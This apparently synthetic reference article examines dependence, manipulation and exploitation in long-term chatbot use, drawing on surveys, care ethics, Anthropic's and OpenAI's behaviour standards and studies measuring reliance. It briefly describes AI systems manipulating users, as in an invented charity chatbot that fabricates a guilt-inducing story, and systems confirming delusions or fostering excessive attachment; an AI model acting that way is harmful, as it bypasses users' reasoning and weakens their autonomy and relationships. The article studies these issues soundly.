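# Dependence, manipulation and commercial exploitation in ongoing use of AI systems, and the limits users can set

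## What ongoing use of an AI system looks like

An AI chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue the text it receives in a fitting way. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many people have used the same chatbot for months or years, for office work and homework, and also for marriage advice and for company in the evening. Ongoing use raises three worries that public debate often treats as one: that people come to need the system too much, that it influences them in ways they would object to if they saw how the influence worked, and that the company behind it profits unfairly from their need.

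### Assistants, companions and agents

General assistants are chatbots or agents that companies sell for many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. In one afternoon, a person may ask the same assistant for a recipe, a spreadsheet formula and an opinion on a quarrel with a sister.

Companion apps have a narrower purpose. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companions as systems built for lasting social and emotional contact, not just for answering questions. Replika users shape a companion's looks and personality. Character.AI users choose among many characters, most of which other users wrote. On a third service, Nomi, one user can keep several companions with separate backstories and put them in a group chat, according to Michael Robb, who presented research by Common Sense Media, a US charity that studies children's media.

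This division follows what companies sell, and people do not always use the products as sold. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users deliberately steer a general assistant into a relationship. Meta has also placed AI characters inside Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, so a teenager can come across one without installing a companion app.

Personal agents are a newer form of general assistant. The user connects the agent to accounts such as email, a calendar or a payment card, and it uses them to do things like answer a message, move an appointment or buy a ticket. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which produces text only after the user types something, an agent can start work on a schedule or when a new email arrives, so it may send the first message of a conversation. Someone who relies on an agent might go days without opening a chat window, so asking people in surveys how often they "use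 a chatbot" is a poor way to measure this kind of reliance.

People were confiding in programs long before these products existed. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA and knew it was a program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

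### From single chats to a habit

ELIZA followed scripted patterns, and Nguyen and colleagues note that its limitations were easy to detect. Such limitations are harder to detect in language models because they can sustain long, open-ended conversations. Someone may still have only one such conversation, but a few other features give people reasons to return.

Memory is the most obvious of them. By itself, a language model retains nothing from a chat once the chat ends. The application around the model saves earlier messages, or short notes drawn from them, and adds the relevant parts to the text the model receives before it replies, so the user no longer has to explain who the sister is. This is convenient, and it also changes how the exchange feels. Robb argues that Nomi's long-term memory creates an illusion of a relationship that deepens over time. It is less clear how much memory adds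 on its own. In a four-week UK trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), participants rated a model with access to their earlier chats no more engaging or likeable than one without it. But they were chatting on a set timetable, so their ratings do not settle whether memory brings people back unprompted.

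Ongoing use involves a stable persona as well as memory. The company sets a model's manner through training and instructions given at the start of every chat, and many users add their own instructions. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among US adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes, 28% had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had assigned it a gender.

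Companies have meanwhile been giving their models a warmer manner. Kirk and colleagues studied "relationship-seeking" behaviour, in which a model acts like a friend through humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the user. They ran 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 through 100 test prompts and had another model, GPT-4.1, score the replies from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost a point a year. Because a model did the scoring, the result is better evidence that models are becoming friendlier than of how friendly any given chatbot seems to a person.

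Voice lets people talk to a chatbot while they cook or drive, and it adds tone and pace to the words. Jaime Banks, a Syracuse University professor who studies human-machine interaction, considers chatbots social even in text. In an interview that Newsday carried, Banks said that they give off social cues and can exchange them.

In the Elon survey, 60% of respondents generally used chatbots on a phone, where an app can prompt the next conversation with a notification that looks much like a text from a friend. Chatbots are also available at any hour. One respondent valued the feeling that "there's always somebody there that wants to talk", and Scientific American, writing about teenagers, counted constant availability among the features that make chatbots appealing and that can also lead young people to them instead of to a human. All of these features have innocent uses. A medication reminder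 needs notifications, and a tutor teaches better with a memory of last week's lesson.

These habits are already fairly old for such a new technology. About half of the Elon respondents had been using AI for one to two years, and 17% for three years or more. Of all respondents, 36% used chatbots daily and another 37% a few times a week. Just over half regularly used only one chatbot.

### How common social use is

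Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked its 2,028 participants, selected to match the UK census, about their previous use of AI. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily, so most of that third did so less than once a week. Younger people were more likely to have used AI in this way, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others. People who sign up for a month of conversations with a chatbot may be keener on AI than others of the same age and sex, so 33% may be somewhat high for the country.

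Most of this use seems to be on general assistants. Kirk and colleagues report that 68% used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT and 5% used AI made for companionship, although their wording doesn't make clear whether these are shares of the whole sample or of the third who had sought company. Similarly, 83% of the social and personal users in the Elon survey had used ChatGPT in the past six months, and 8% had used Character.AI. A warning label shown only on companion apps would therefore not reach most of these users.

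The firmest figures for US adults come from the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, about a quarter used them daily, and 4% described their use as almost constant. Looking things up was the most common purpose. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), a breakdown of the same survey, 10% of adults had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts use for emotional support at 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those over 65.

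Elon's headline figure is much larger, with 27% of US adult internet users classed as "AI companion users". Rainie and Husser (2026), who ran the survey, report that YouGov screened 4,031 adults and that 1,000 qualified because they had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was amusing themselves. The two surveys come close to agreeing once entertainment is set aside. About 38% of Elon's group, or roughly 10% of adult internet users, had asked for advice on personal matters, and a fifth, or roughly 5%, had turned to AI when lonely. Pew's figures are 10% and 4%, though the questions and time spans differ. People classed as companion users do not necessarily see their AI as a companion. In this group, 31% considered it a friend, 53% did not, and 15% found it more complicated than that.

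Figures for teenagers vary even more with the question asked. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. It found that 64% used chatbots, about three in ten of them every day or more, while 16% had used one for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. A few months earlier, Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) reported that 72% of a sample of 1,060 teenagers had used an AI companion at some point and that half used one regularly. That 72% is a larger share than told Pew they used any chatbot, so the two groups almost certainly understood the questions differently. Pew's questions are the better guide to how many teenagers turn to AI for comfort or conversation.

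Younger children use these systems too. In June, Common Sense Media (2026) reported that 86% of 1,204 surveyed children aged 9 to 17 used AI of some kind, nearly a quarter of them daily. In October, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reported that more than a third of nine-year-olds were users, although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), from the same month, describes children who turn to chatbots for homework and when they feel stressed, lonely or anxious.

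The best recent source outside Britain and America is a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Among those with an AI companion, almost half of the Australians rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of the Poles.

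### Dependence, manipulation and exploitation

Rainie and Anderson (2026) polled American users of language models in May 2026 for *Human Purpose in Peril*, and 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers, while 22% said they had felt manipulated. Respondents may mean many things by "dependent" and "manipulated", so both terms need to be defined.

Dependence means regularly needing an AI system for a task, a decision or emotional support. The word is neutral, since people also depend on glasses and bus timetables. Dependence becomes excessive when it is compulsive, crowds out other support, or weakens abilities and judgment that the person values. Nguyen and colleagues draw a similar line for emotional support, based on the nature of the reliance rather than its amount.

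Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits weaknesses in their reasoning or emotions. Philosophers dispute the details, but the core idea is that the influence does not rely on the person's own weighing of reasons. Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's need or weakness, which can happen even when that person agrees to the deal and gains from it.

Dependence, manipulation and commercial exploitation can each occur without the other two. In one invented case, a man with dyslexia has put every letter he writes through a language model for two years. The model is free, runs on his own computer, and gives him honest corrections. He depends on it because he would struggle without it, but nobody is manipulating his emotions or making money from him.

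Suppose a smoker uses a health charity's chatbot once and never returns to it. The chatbot produces an invented story about a dying father that plays on the smoker's guilt over his own children, and he books an appointment to quit. The charity has manipulated him, even though it means him well and makes no money from the chat.

In the third case, a tenant has until midnight to answer an eviction notice. An AI letter-writing service detects the urgency, charges her twenty times its normal price and shows her both prices. She understands the offer, pays, gets a good letter and keeps her home. She was not deceived and she will not need the service again, yet most people would say the company took unfair advantage of her.

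The cases also need different remedies. A price cap would help the tenant but not the smoker, who paid nothing. A ban on invented stories would protect the smoker. The man with dyslexia may need no remedy, unless he wants to be able to write letters without his computer.

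## When dependence is healthy and when it is not

People depend on glasses, doctors and friends, and there is nothing wrong with that. A woman with diabetes relies on her pharmacist and on a doctor whose reasoning she mostly can't check. Nearly everyone has a friend to call when something goes wrong, and having no such friend would be more worrying. Regular need alone therefore doesn't make dependence on an AI system excessive, and the obvious warning signs are less reliable than they seem.

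Philosophers who write on the ethics of care treat dependence as the ordinary human condition. Eva Kittay, whose daughter has severe cognitive disabilities, argues in *Love's Labor* (1999) that everyone is wholly dependent as an infant, many people become so again through illness or age, and some remain so all their lives. Theories that treat society as a bargain among independent adults leave out these people and those who look after them, who often come to need someone else's income because caring takes up their working hours. On this account, adults who seem independent mostly are not, because they rely on other people's care.

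If Kittay is right, a disabled man who needs help from an assistant with every letter has no failing to correct, and urging him to manage alone would be a kind of prejudice. But Kittay defends relationships in which a carer attends to the good of one particular person. A company can meet someone's need without doing that, so it may be a bad helper even when the need is normal.

In *Healthy Dependency* (2003), the psychologists Robert Bornstein and Mary Languirand contrast healthy dependency between people with two unhealthy patterns, overdependence and detachment. Overdependent people see themselves as weak, seek reassurance whether or not they need it, and fear that others will leave. Detached people cannot bring themselves to rely on anyone, even when they should. People with healthy dependency ask for help without shame when it is useful, and tend to learn from it, whereas overdependent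 people ask in order to avoid the task.

It is easy to forget detachment when debating whether people use AI too much. A man with failing sight might be too proud to let an AI assistant read him his post, and so miss a hospital appointment. Telling him to rely on technology less would be bad advice. But Bornstein and Languirand were writing about relationships between people, and someone who clings to a spouse may treat software casually, or the reverse.

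### The dependency paradox

In *The Dependency Paradox in Close Relationships* (2007), Brooke Feeney, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that people would become more independent when their partners answered their calls for help, though common sense suggests they would become needier. She based this on attachment theory, which holds that children explore more freely when they trust a caregiver to be there if something goes wrong. Feeney thought the same might hold for adults.

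In two studies of couples, Feeney found that people whose partners accepted their dependence when they needed support were more self-sufficient. The evidence came from partners' own reports, laboratory observation, an experiment that varied the help one partner seemed to give while the other worked on a task, and a six-month follow-up of how people pursued their own goals. Much of this evidence is correlational, and a capable, easy-going person may both attract an accepting partner and manage well alone. The experiment addresses that possibility for one laboratory task, but not for a marriage.

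An AI system can fill some of the partner's role. It is available at any hour, and a nervous man can rehearse a call to his landlord four times without trying anyone's patience. If he then makes the call, he has used the AI system much as Feeney's participants used their partners.

There are reasons to doubt that a chatbot can fully take the place of a supportive partner. Attachment theorists think accepting someone's dependence works because the person can count on help in real trouble and so stops worrying about it, but a company can change the model, raise the price or close the service. A partner usually benefits from the other person's independence, and will sometimes say "you can do this one yourself". A company that judges success by the number of messages has no such incentive, although one that sells an assistant to employers on the time it saves might. People also try things alone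 while their partners are asleep or at work, but a chatbot is always available.

Feeney's result therefore doesn't automatically transfer to chatbots, but it suggests what to look for. If support is working as it does in a good relationship, the user should do more without the system over time. The nervous man should eventually ring the landlord without rehearsing first. If he starts rehearsing calls he used to make without a thought, he is becoming more dependent.

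### Six warning signs and their exceptions

Time spent is the easiest thing to measure, and it is informative at the extreme, since someone who chats for eleven hours a day has little time left for sleep, work or other people. But a blind woman may have an assistant describe shelves, menus and street signs to her all day and be able to do more as a result. A man can also hand over his judgment in five minutes a day, if he asks a chatbot before each message to his girlfriend whether he should be annoyed. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a threshold based on intensity alone would require somebody to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much. Researchers who study AI advice at work have a clearer test, because they can say that a user relied too much when the user accepted a wrong answer, but emotional support can't be marked right or wrong in that way.

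Onlookers worry more than they should about users' affection for an AI system. Affection can sometimes lead to harm. Earlier research cited by Nguyen and colleagues found users who put a chatbot's needs before their own, and a woman who stays up until three because her companion "would be lonely" is losing sleep because she is fond of it. But a retired teacher may love a character with whom she has written two years of detective stories, much as readers love the hero of a long series, without being harmed by it. Dependence also often involves no affection. Someone can find an assistant's manner irritating and still be unable to send a text without it.

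Distress at losing an AI system can reveal a real problem, but it does not by itself show that the dependence was unhealthy. When the companion app Soulmate was about to shut down, users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. People also grieve for friends and dogs, roughly in proportion to what they have lost. Someone who felt no distress at any loss would not be healthy either, and Bornstein and Languirand might well call him detached. How a person copes is more telling than how sad they are. A man who becomes frantic because a service has been down for an hour and he can't decide what to eat without it has a problem. A user who cries over the shutdown but goes to work the next day has lost something good, and her sadness does not mean that having it was bad for her.

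Most people who worry about companion apps probably have **displacement** in mind, where the chatbot takes the place of friends and family. A student who stops answering friends' messages because the chatbot is easier company is a clear case. But displacement can also leave someone better off, as when a woman talks her relationship over with an assistant and then, without being pushed by it, sees much less of a boyfriend who belittles her. Judged by displacement alone, a housebound woman whom nobody visits would have no problem even if the chatbot had become her entire social life, because she has no one to displace. Counting lost contacts also leaves out what those contacts were like. A man who stops ringing his sister at two in the morning may be relieving her of a burden, or he may be giving up the calls that kept them close.

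Losing a skill is a form of dependence, because the person now needs help with a task they could once do alone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. On this view, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needed it to hold accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgments or act in line with their values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is, according to the paper, no less empowered.

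Personal letters differ from navigation because people often find out what they think by working out what to say. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent messages drafted by the AI and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These users could presumably still write, but they had skipped the step of deciding what they meant. The researchers make a similar point with a hypothetical resident who values a forest but is short of time, and has an AI draft a public comment on plans to clear it. If the comment doesn't express her real position, she has acted against her values without losing any skill.

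But their test is narrower than what people care about. A weekend sailor who took pride in using her sextant has lost something if she can no longer use it, even though GPS is more accurate. This is why the definition of excessive dependence refers to abilities that the person values. The definition still has gaps. A sixteen-year-old who has had a chatbot write every apology since he was twelve shows no decline from his younger self, because he never learned the skill. The proper comparison is with what he would otherwise have learned. The definition can also wrongly attribute a decline to dependence. A man with a degenerative illness may rely more and more on dictation as his handwriting deteriorates, but the illness caused the decline.

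**Inability to stop** is a sign of unhealthy dependence when people keep using something compulsively, against their better judgment, rather than because they need it. A man who deletes an app every Sunday because he hates what it does to his evenings, and reinstalls it by Tuesday, has a problem however long he uses it and however he feels about it. A deaf employee who would love to be rid of live captions can't stop using them either, but only because she can't follow the meeting without them. Clinicians still dispute whether compulsive chatbot use amounts to addiction.

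It also does not cover people who never want to stop. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described such a person, a "willing addict" who cannot give up the drug but is glad to want it and would try to keep the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt argued that people have wishes about their own wishes, and that it matters whether the two agree. For chatbots, this means asking whether a person who has thought it over is content to depend on one.

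### Endorsement on reflection, and the companies' standards

Anthropic has adopted roughly this test. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write, "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The case changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People go back to such a friend because the friendship is worth having, not out of compulsion.

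The test is attractive because it allows the same habit to be fine for one person and bad for another. Two people may each have an assistant write all their Spanish messages. One runs a small hotel and only wants the bookings confirmed, while the other is trying to learn Spanish. Counting hours or messages would not distinguish the two cases. The test also gives the results one would hope for with the blind woman and the sailor, since she would presumably endorse her reliance and the sailor might not.

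OpenAI judges dependence mainly by its effect on users' relationships with other people. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, a rule headed "Respect real-world ties" bars any relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". In one example, a user reports romantic feelings for the assistant, and the approved reply is that these are all right as long as they don't affect real-life relationships or lead the user to withdraw from what matters. The model should not return the feelings or hint at an exclusive bond. If someone asks whether to leave a boyfriend, the model should help them think and leave the decision to them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) applies a similar standard to emotional reliance, where the concern is signs of exclusive attachment at the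 expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

OpenAI placed the rule on real-world ties at what it calls root level, so neither users nor developers could switch it off. The companies' positions therefore differ on a man who decides, after careful thought, that he prefers chatbots to people. His reliance may be acceptable under Askell and Carlsmith's sentence alone, though their remarks about other support would still apply. Under OpenAI's rule, the model must not encourage such a relationship, however carefully he has thought about it. OpenAI risks overriding his considered choice, while Anthropic's approach could mean respecting a preference that the product helped to create.

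The two have since moved somewhat closer. OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) quotes a passage on reflection from the new version, which asks the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think longer. For instance, the model can point out to someone about to send an angry email that they might regret it. But it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

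That caution applies equally to Anthropic's phrase "would endorse", which requires someone to predict what the user would think on reflection. If the model makes that prediction silently, the user never does the reflecting. Asking the user is better, though it is tiresome if the model asks every time someone wants a spreadsheet formula.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The older examples on real-world ties have the same weakness. When a user talks of giving up on all their friends, the chatbot is forbidden to invite them to rely on it instead, a reply hardly anyone would defend. A harder example would be a user with two good friends who still prefers to take bad news to the chatbot first.

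These documents are statements of intent, and both companies acknowledge that their models don't always live up to them. They also leave a good deal out. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) cites the company's stated intention to optimise responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but adds that the Model Spec describes the model and not the entire product. Someone must also still judge which of a user's hours were "non-beneficial", which is the original problem.

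### When use shapes the judge

The main objection to the endorsement test is that the person reflecting may no longer be a neutral judge. *Sour Grapes* (1983), by Jon Elster, is the best-known treatment of the general problem, which is that people adjust what they want to what they have. A man who has spent two years with an AI companion that never interrupts, sulks or asks for favours may come to find other people too demanding. If asked, he will sincerely say that he endorses the time he spends with it. Trials can measure whether weeks of use change what people later want, but the objection matters even if this happens only to some users.

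Approval in the moment is a poor substitute for reflection. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. The ratings alone can't show whether this is because people like things that are bad for them in the long run or because many people have a robust desire to defer. The researchers allow for the second explanation, and they do not regard deference as a fault in itself.

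A person would do well to stop using the AI for a fortnight before judging whether his dependence on it is healthy. He can then weigh it against real alternatives, such as ringing his brother, going to choir or having an early night. The pause removes some of what distorts his judgment, such as the habit of reaching for his phone when he sits down at nine. It also lets him find out whether he sleeps better and whether he rings his brother.

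A fortnight's break from a chatbot may not undo the effects of long use. Over the first few days a user may simply miss it, and whatever people miss badly tends to seem indispensable. If two years of use have worn down his patience with people, he may spend the fortnight among them, find them tiresome, and go back with a clear head but the same altered tastes. A nineteen-year-old who has confided in AI since she was twelve can't compare her views with those she held as an adult before using it. Others have poor alternatives. A housebound woman may reasonably decide that she wants the chatbot back, but partly because she has little other company. For someone who needs an assistant to read medicine labels, the break would be a hardship or even a danger, so she could only imagine it.

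In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the philosopher John Christman asks not only whether people accept a desire now, but also whether they would have resisted its development had they been paying attention to it. A woman who learns that her app sent its messages at the hours when she was usually loneliest may well disown the habit that followed. She probably won't if she learns that she kept coming back because the app explained her tax forms clearly. But to judge this she needs to know how the product works, and often only the company does. She might also object to how a habit started and still be glad to have it, as people sometimes are about piano lessons they were forced to take.

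So a person's endorsement of their use after a pause is the best single guide, but a fallible one. It deserves more trust when the person gave the same answer before heavy use began, or gives it again after living with an alternative for some months. Where those answers conflict, the other criteria help show how far to trust the person's judgment. Repeated failed attempts to stop suggest that the person's reflection isn't controlling what they do. A shrinking circle of friends suggests that the alternatives they are weighing have become worse since they started. The chatbot is a poor adviser on whether the dependence is healthy, even though it may be very good at helping with the angry email.

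### Three cases

The table below, which is this reference's own synthesis, applies all seven criteria to three invented people. A widower talks to a companion app for about an hour every night, mostly about his day and his late wife, and still sees his friends on Thursdays and his daughter on Sundays. An employee used to be proud of how well she wrote difficult emails, but after having an AI assistant draft them for eighteen months, she can't finish one alone. The third person cancels most of her plans so she can stay home with a chatbot.

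| Criterion | Widower who chats nightly | Employee who can't write a difficult email alone | Person who cancels plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | An hour a day; not a concern | Ten minutes a day; the count misses her problem | Five hours most evenings; a warning |
| Affection | Strong, and harmless so far | None | Strong, but not the problem in itself |
| Distress at losing it | He would grieve and carry on | She panics if the service is down before a deadline | She is restless within an hour |
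| Displacement of people | None | Slight: she no longer asks a colleague for advice | Clear |
| Loss of valued skills | None | Clear | Possible: she finds dinner conversation harder |
| Inability to stop | He skips nights easily when his family stays | She can stop for routine emails, not for hard ones | She has tried twice and gone back within days |
| Endorsement after a pause | Probably yes | No for hard emails, yes for spelling | Uncertain: she says she prefers it, but has never managed a pause |

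The widower's dependence is healthy, even though his affection and likely grief would alarm an onlooker first. It would be worth asking him again if he started missing his Thursdays.

The employee's dependence is excessive in one narrow respect. Her hours of use and her affection for the assistant don't show it, but her panic when the service is down before a deadline is a clue. She could keep using the assistant but write the first draft herself and then ask for criticism, which is closer to how Bornstein and Languirand think healthy people use help. If she tells the assistant that she wants to get better at this, then under Askell and Carlsmith's standard it should coach her instead of writing the email.

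For the person who cancels plans, nearly every criterion suggests that her dependence is unhealthy. Only her own stated preference suggests otherwise, and her two failed attempts to cut down are a good reason to doubt it. The cancelled evenings would look much better if the plans were with friends who drink heavily and she has been trying to see less of them, but she would still be using the chatbot more than she had decided to.

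## How dependence is measured and how common it is

The widower, the employee and the woman who cancels her plans are easy to judge because their cases include every relevant fact. Researchers may have only a transcript, a company's logs or someone's answers to a questionnaire, each of which leaves out most of the person's life. Nobody has yet measured what share of users are excessively dependent on AI. Published figures range from 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users to 63% of a set of companion-app transcripts, mainly because researchers counted different things.

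### Fourteen behaviours in donated chats

The 63% figure comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who wanted to separate how people rely on a companion from whether it harms them. They used 44 earlier papers to list 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, and another 69 to list 35 harms. They call the combined lists the Taxonomy of Relational Risks.

They applied it to chats that users of Character.AI and Replika had donated to an earlier project. They first removed 41 transcripts of pure storytelling, because a user's words in these might belong to a character. This left 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Three to five of the researchers read each transcript and labelled every user message that showed one of the behaviours. They kept a label only if most of them agreed on it.

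At least one reliance behaviour appeared in 72 of the transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). A few people accounted for most of the reliance, with five transcripts containing 60.7% of the messages labelled as reliance, and two of those five containing 43%. The typical transcript with any reliance behaviour had four labelled messages.

The 63.2% depends heavily on two broad codes. One is sharing one's private life, which covers any personally meaningful disclosure that isn't purely practical. The codebook's example is a user who mentions that their parents have been fighting and that it has been hard. The other is treating the AI as a genuine companion, which covers affection and questions about the AI's supposed experiences. One user was labelled this way for asking a character about its "life as a spy". These two codes make up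 62% of all the labels, and neither describes behaviour that would meet the criteria for excessive dependence. Nguyen and colleagues agree that no single behaviour on their list establishes dependence or harm.

The figures for the narrower codes are much lower. Users relied on the AI for comfort or emotional relief in 16 of the 114 transcripts (14%), and gave it real authority over emotional judgments, such as whether they were overthinking a quarrel, in 13 (11%). In five transcripts a user described the AI as better than people or irreplaceable, and in five a user expressed less need to talk to others. Only one user, in one message, reported being unable to stop.

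That last number is a poor measure of how often people can't stop. Users received the label only if they told the chatbot that they were struggling to cut down and kept coming back. A man who deletes the app every Sunday and reinstalls it by Tuesday may never mention it, and his transcript would then show only a two-day gap. Many of the transcripts covered too little time to show even that. Among the 63 donors whose files had usable dates, the median chat history spanned a tenth of a day, or less than two and a half hours.

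Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could find the behaviours automatically. They ran three openly available models on one message at a time, with up to five messages of context on either side. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard. Every set-up missed the only case of compulsive return and all five cases of a user feeling less need to talk to others. Missing a single case doesn't show that compulsive return is impossible to detect, but eleven messages are unlikely to reveal a habit that plays out over weeks. Session times and repeated reinstallations, which companies have on record, would be better evidence.

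The reported harms also need careful interpretation. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was furious, and the researchers reasonably counted his distress as a harm. Another user despaired when a chatbot advised her to see a therapist, because the advice reminded her that she couldn't afford one. The researchers counted this as a harm too, although the advice was sensible. Their list of harms also includes "dependency" and "attachment", which helps explain why emotional dependence on the AI so often appeared alongside harm. In 11 of the 25 pairings of that behaviour with a harm, the harm was dependency.

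Even under these broad definitions, at least 60 of the 72 transcripts with a reliance behaviour contained no visible harm. The researchers could not see what happened after the chats ended, and people who donate their conversations may differ from those who don't.

### A stricter test on Claude

Sharma and colleagues used far more data and a much stricter definition of dependence. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant chats, such as routine technical work, and kept about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each chat as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, so that no person had to read them.

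The researchers mainly studied situational disempowerment, the distortion of a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Because they could rarely tell a person's values from a transcript, they mostly rated the potential for disempowerment, which is present when, for example, Claude confirms a delusion, decides who is right in a marriage, or writes every message in a courtship. They rated reliance on a separate scale, as something that might make disempowerment more likely.

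That scale's instructions base the rating on how the user manages when the AI is unavailable. A user who can manage normally without it is rated "none", however much they use it. Under the instructions, the model should not count long conversations, frequent sessions, questions about many parts of life, or vulnerable disclosures as dependence. Calling the AI a friend doesn't count either, since attachment has a separate scale. So a message that Nguyen and colleagues would label as sharing one's private life is not evidence of dependence on this scale.

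The instructions include an invented example for each level. In the mild example, a user sends one email without having Claude check it and then worries all day. In the moderate one, a user comes back three times in a day about the same argument with a boss because nothing else calms them down. In the severe one, a user has to stop themselves from opening the app to decide what to have for lunch. The widower with the companion app would probably score "none" for reliance. The employee who panics before a deadline might score "moderate", but only if she told Claude about the panic.

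Sharma and colleagues analysed 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance. If those are all the conversations the model flagged, they make up about 0.26% of the sample. In roughly a quarter of them, the user's other support was absent, estranged or rejected. In most of the rest, the user had some human support but felt that it left gaps.

Severe potential for disempowerment was rarer. The most common form, in which Claude might distort someone's picture of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also found signs that harm had actually happened: users appeared to have acted on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have regretted a message Claude had written in 0.018%. Both figures are probably underestimates, since users who regret taking Claude's advice don't always come back and say so.

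The averages are low partly because about 40% of the conversations with Claude were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Potential for disempowerment also rose with the level of reliance. But the same model rated both from the same text, so some users may have scored high on both scales just because they sounded helpless.

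All these figures are for conversations, and nobody can convert them into a share of people. A woman who opens a new chat before each text to her boyfriend may have ten short conversations a day, none of which looks worrying by itself. Another user might have thirty flagged conversations in the week and be counted thirty times. The ratings are also rough. On a test set of 50 conversations, the model's rating matched a human rater's exactly 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can affect the 0.26% figure, which includes moderate reliance but not mild reliance, the level below it.

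### OpenAI's estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to Platformer, a technology newsletter, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

To reach its estimate of 1.2 million people, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to healthy and worrying use, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and searched real conversations for matches. The estimate focuses on attachment that crowds out the rest of a person's life, which is much closer to excessive dependence than what studies capture by coding conversations for private disclosures. But it covers only emotional reliance, so it doesn't count an employee merely because they can't write a difficult email without ChatGPT.

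The figure also covers only one week. The share over a year would still be about 0.15% if the same people show these signs every week, but much higher if people go through a bad month and recover. OpenAI called the estimate an initial one that might change materially, and did not publish how often its detection system is wrong.

Earlier research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found a similar pattern. The vast majority of the ChatGPT conversations they assessed showed no signs of empathy, affection or support. Even among heavy users of the voice mode, only a small group had emotionally expressive conversations much of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also found emotional talk concentrated among a small group of users on companion apps, where one would expect it to be common. An average over all users is therefore a poor guide to the few who use these systems most intensely.

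### Why most flags can be wrong

Error rates matter a great deal when a condition is rare. Suppose that 1% of users are excessively dependent, and that a company builds a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, meaning it flags 90% of dependent users and correctly leaves 95% of other users unflagged.

Among 10,000 users, 100 are dependent and the detector flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 are not, but it wrongly flags 5% of them, which is 495 people. So it flags 585 people in all, and is right about 90 of them:

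0.90 × 0.01 / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

Only about 15% of the flagged users are dependent. A company that counted every flagged user as dependent would report a rate of 5.85%, almost six times the true rate. If the true rate were 0.15%, fewer than 3% of the users flagged by the same detector would be dependent.

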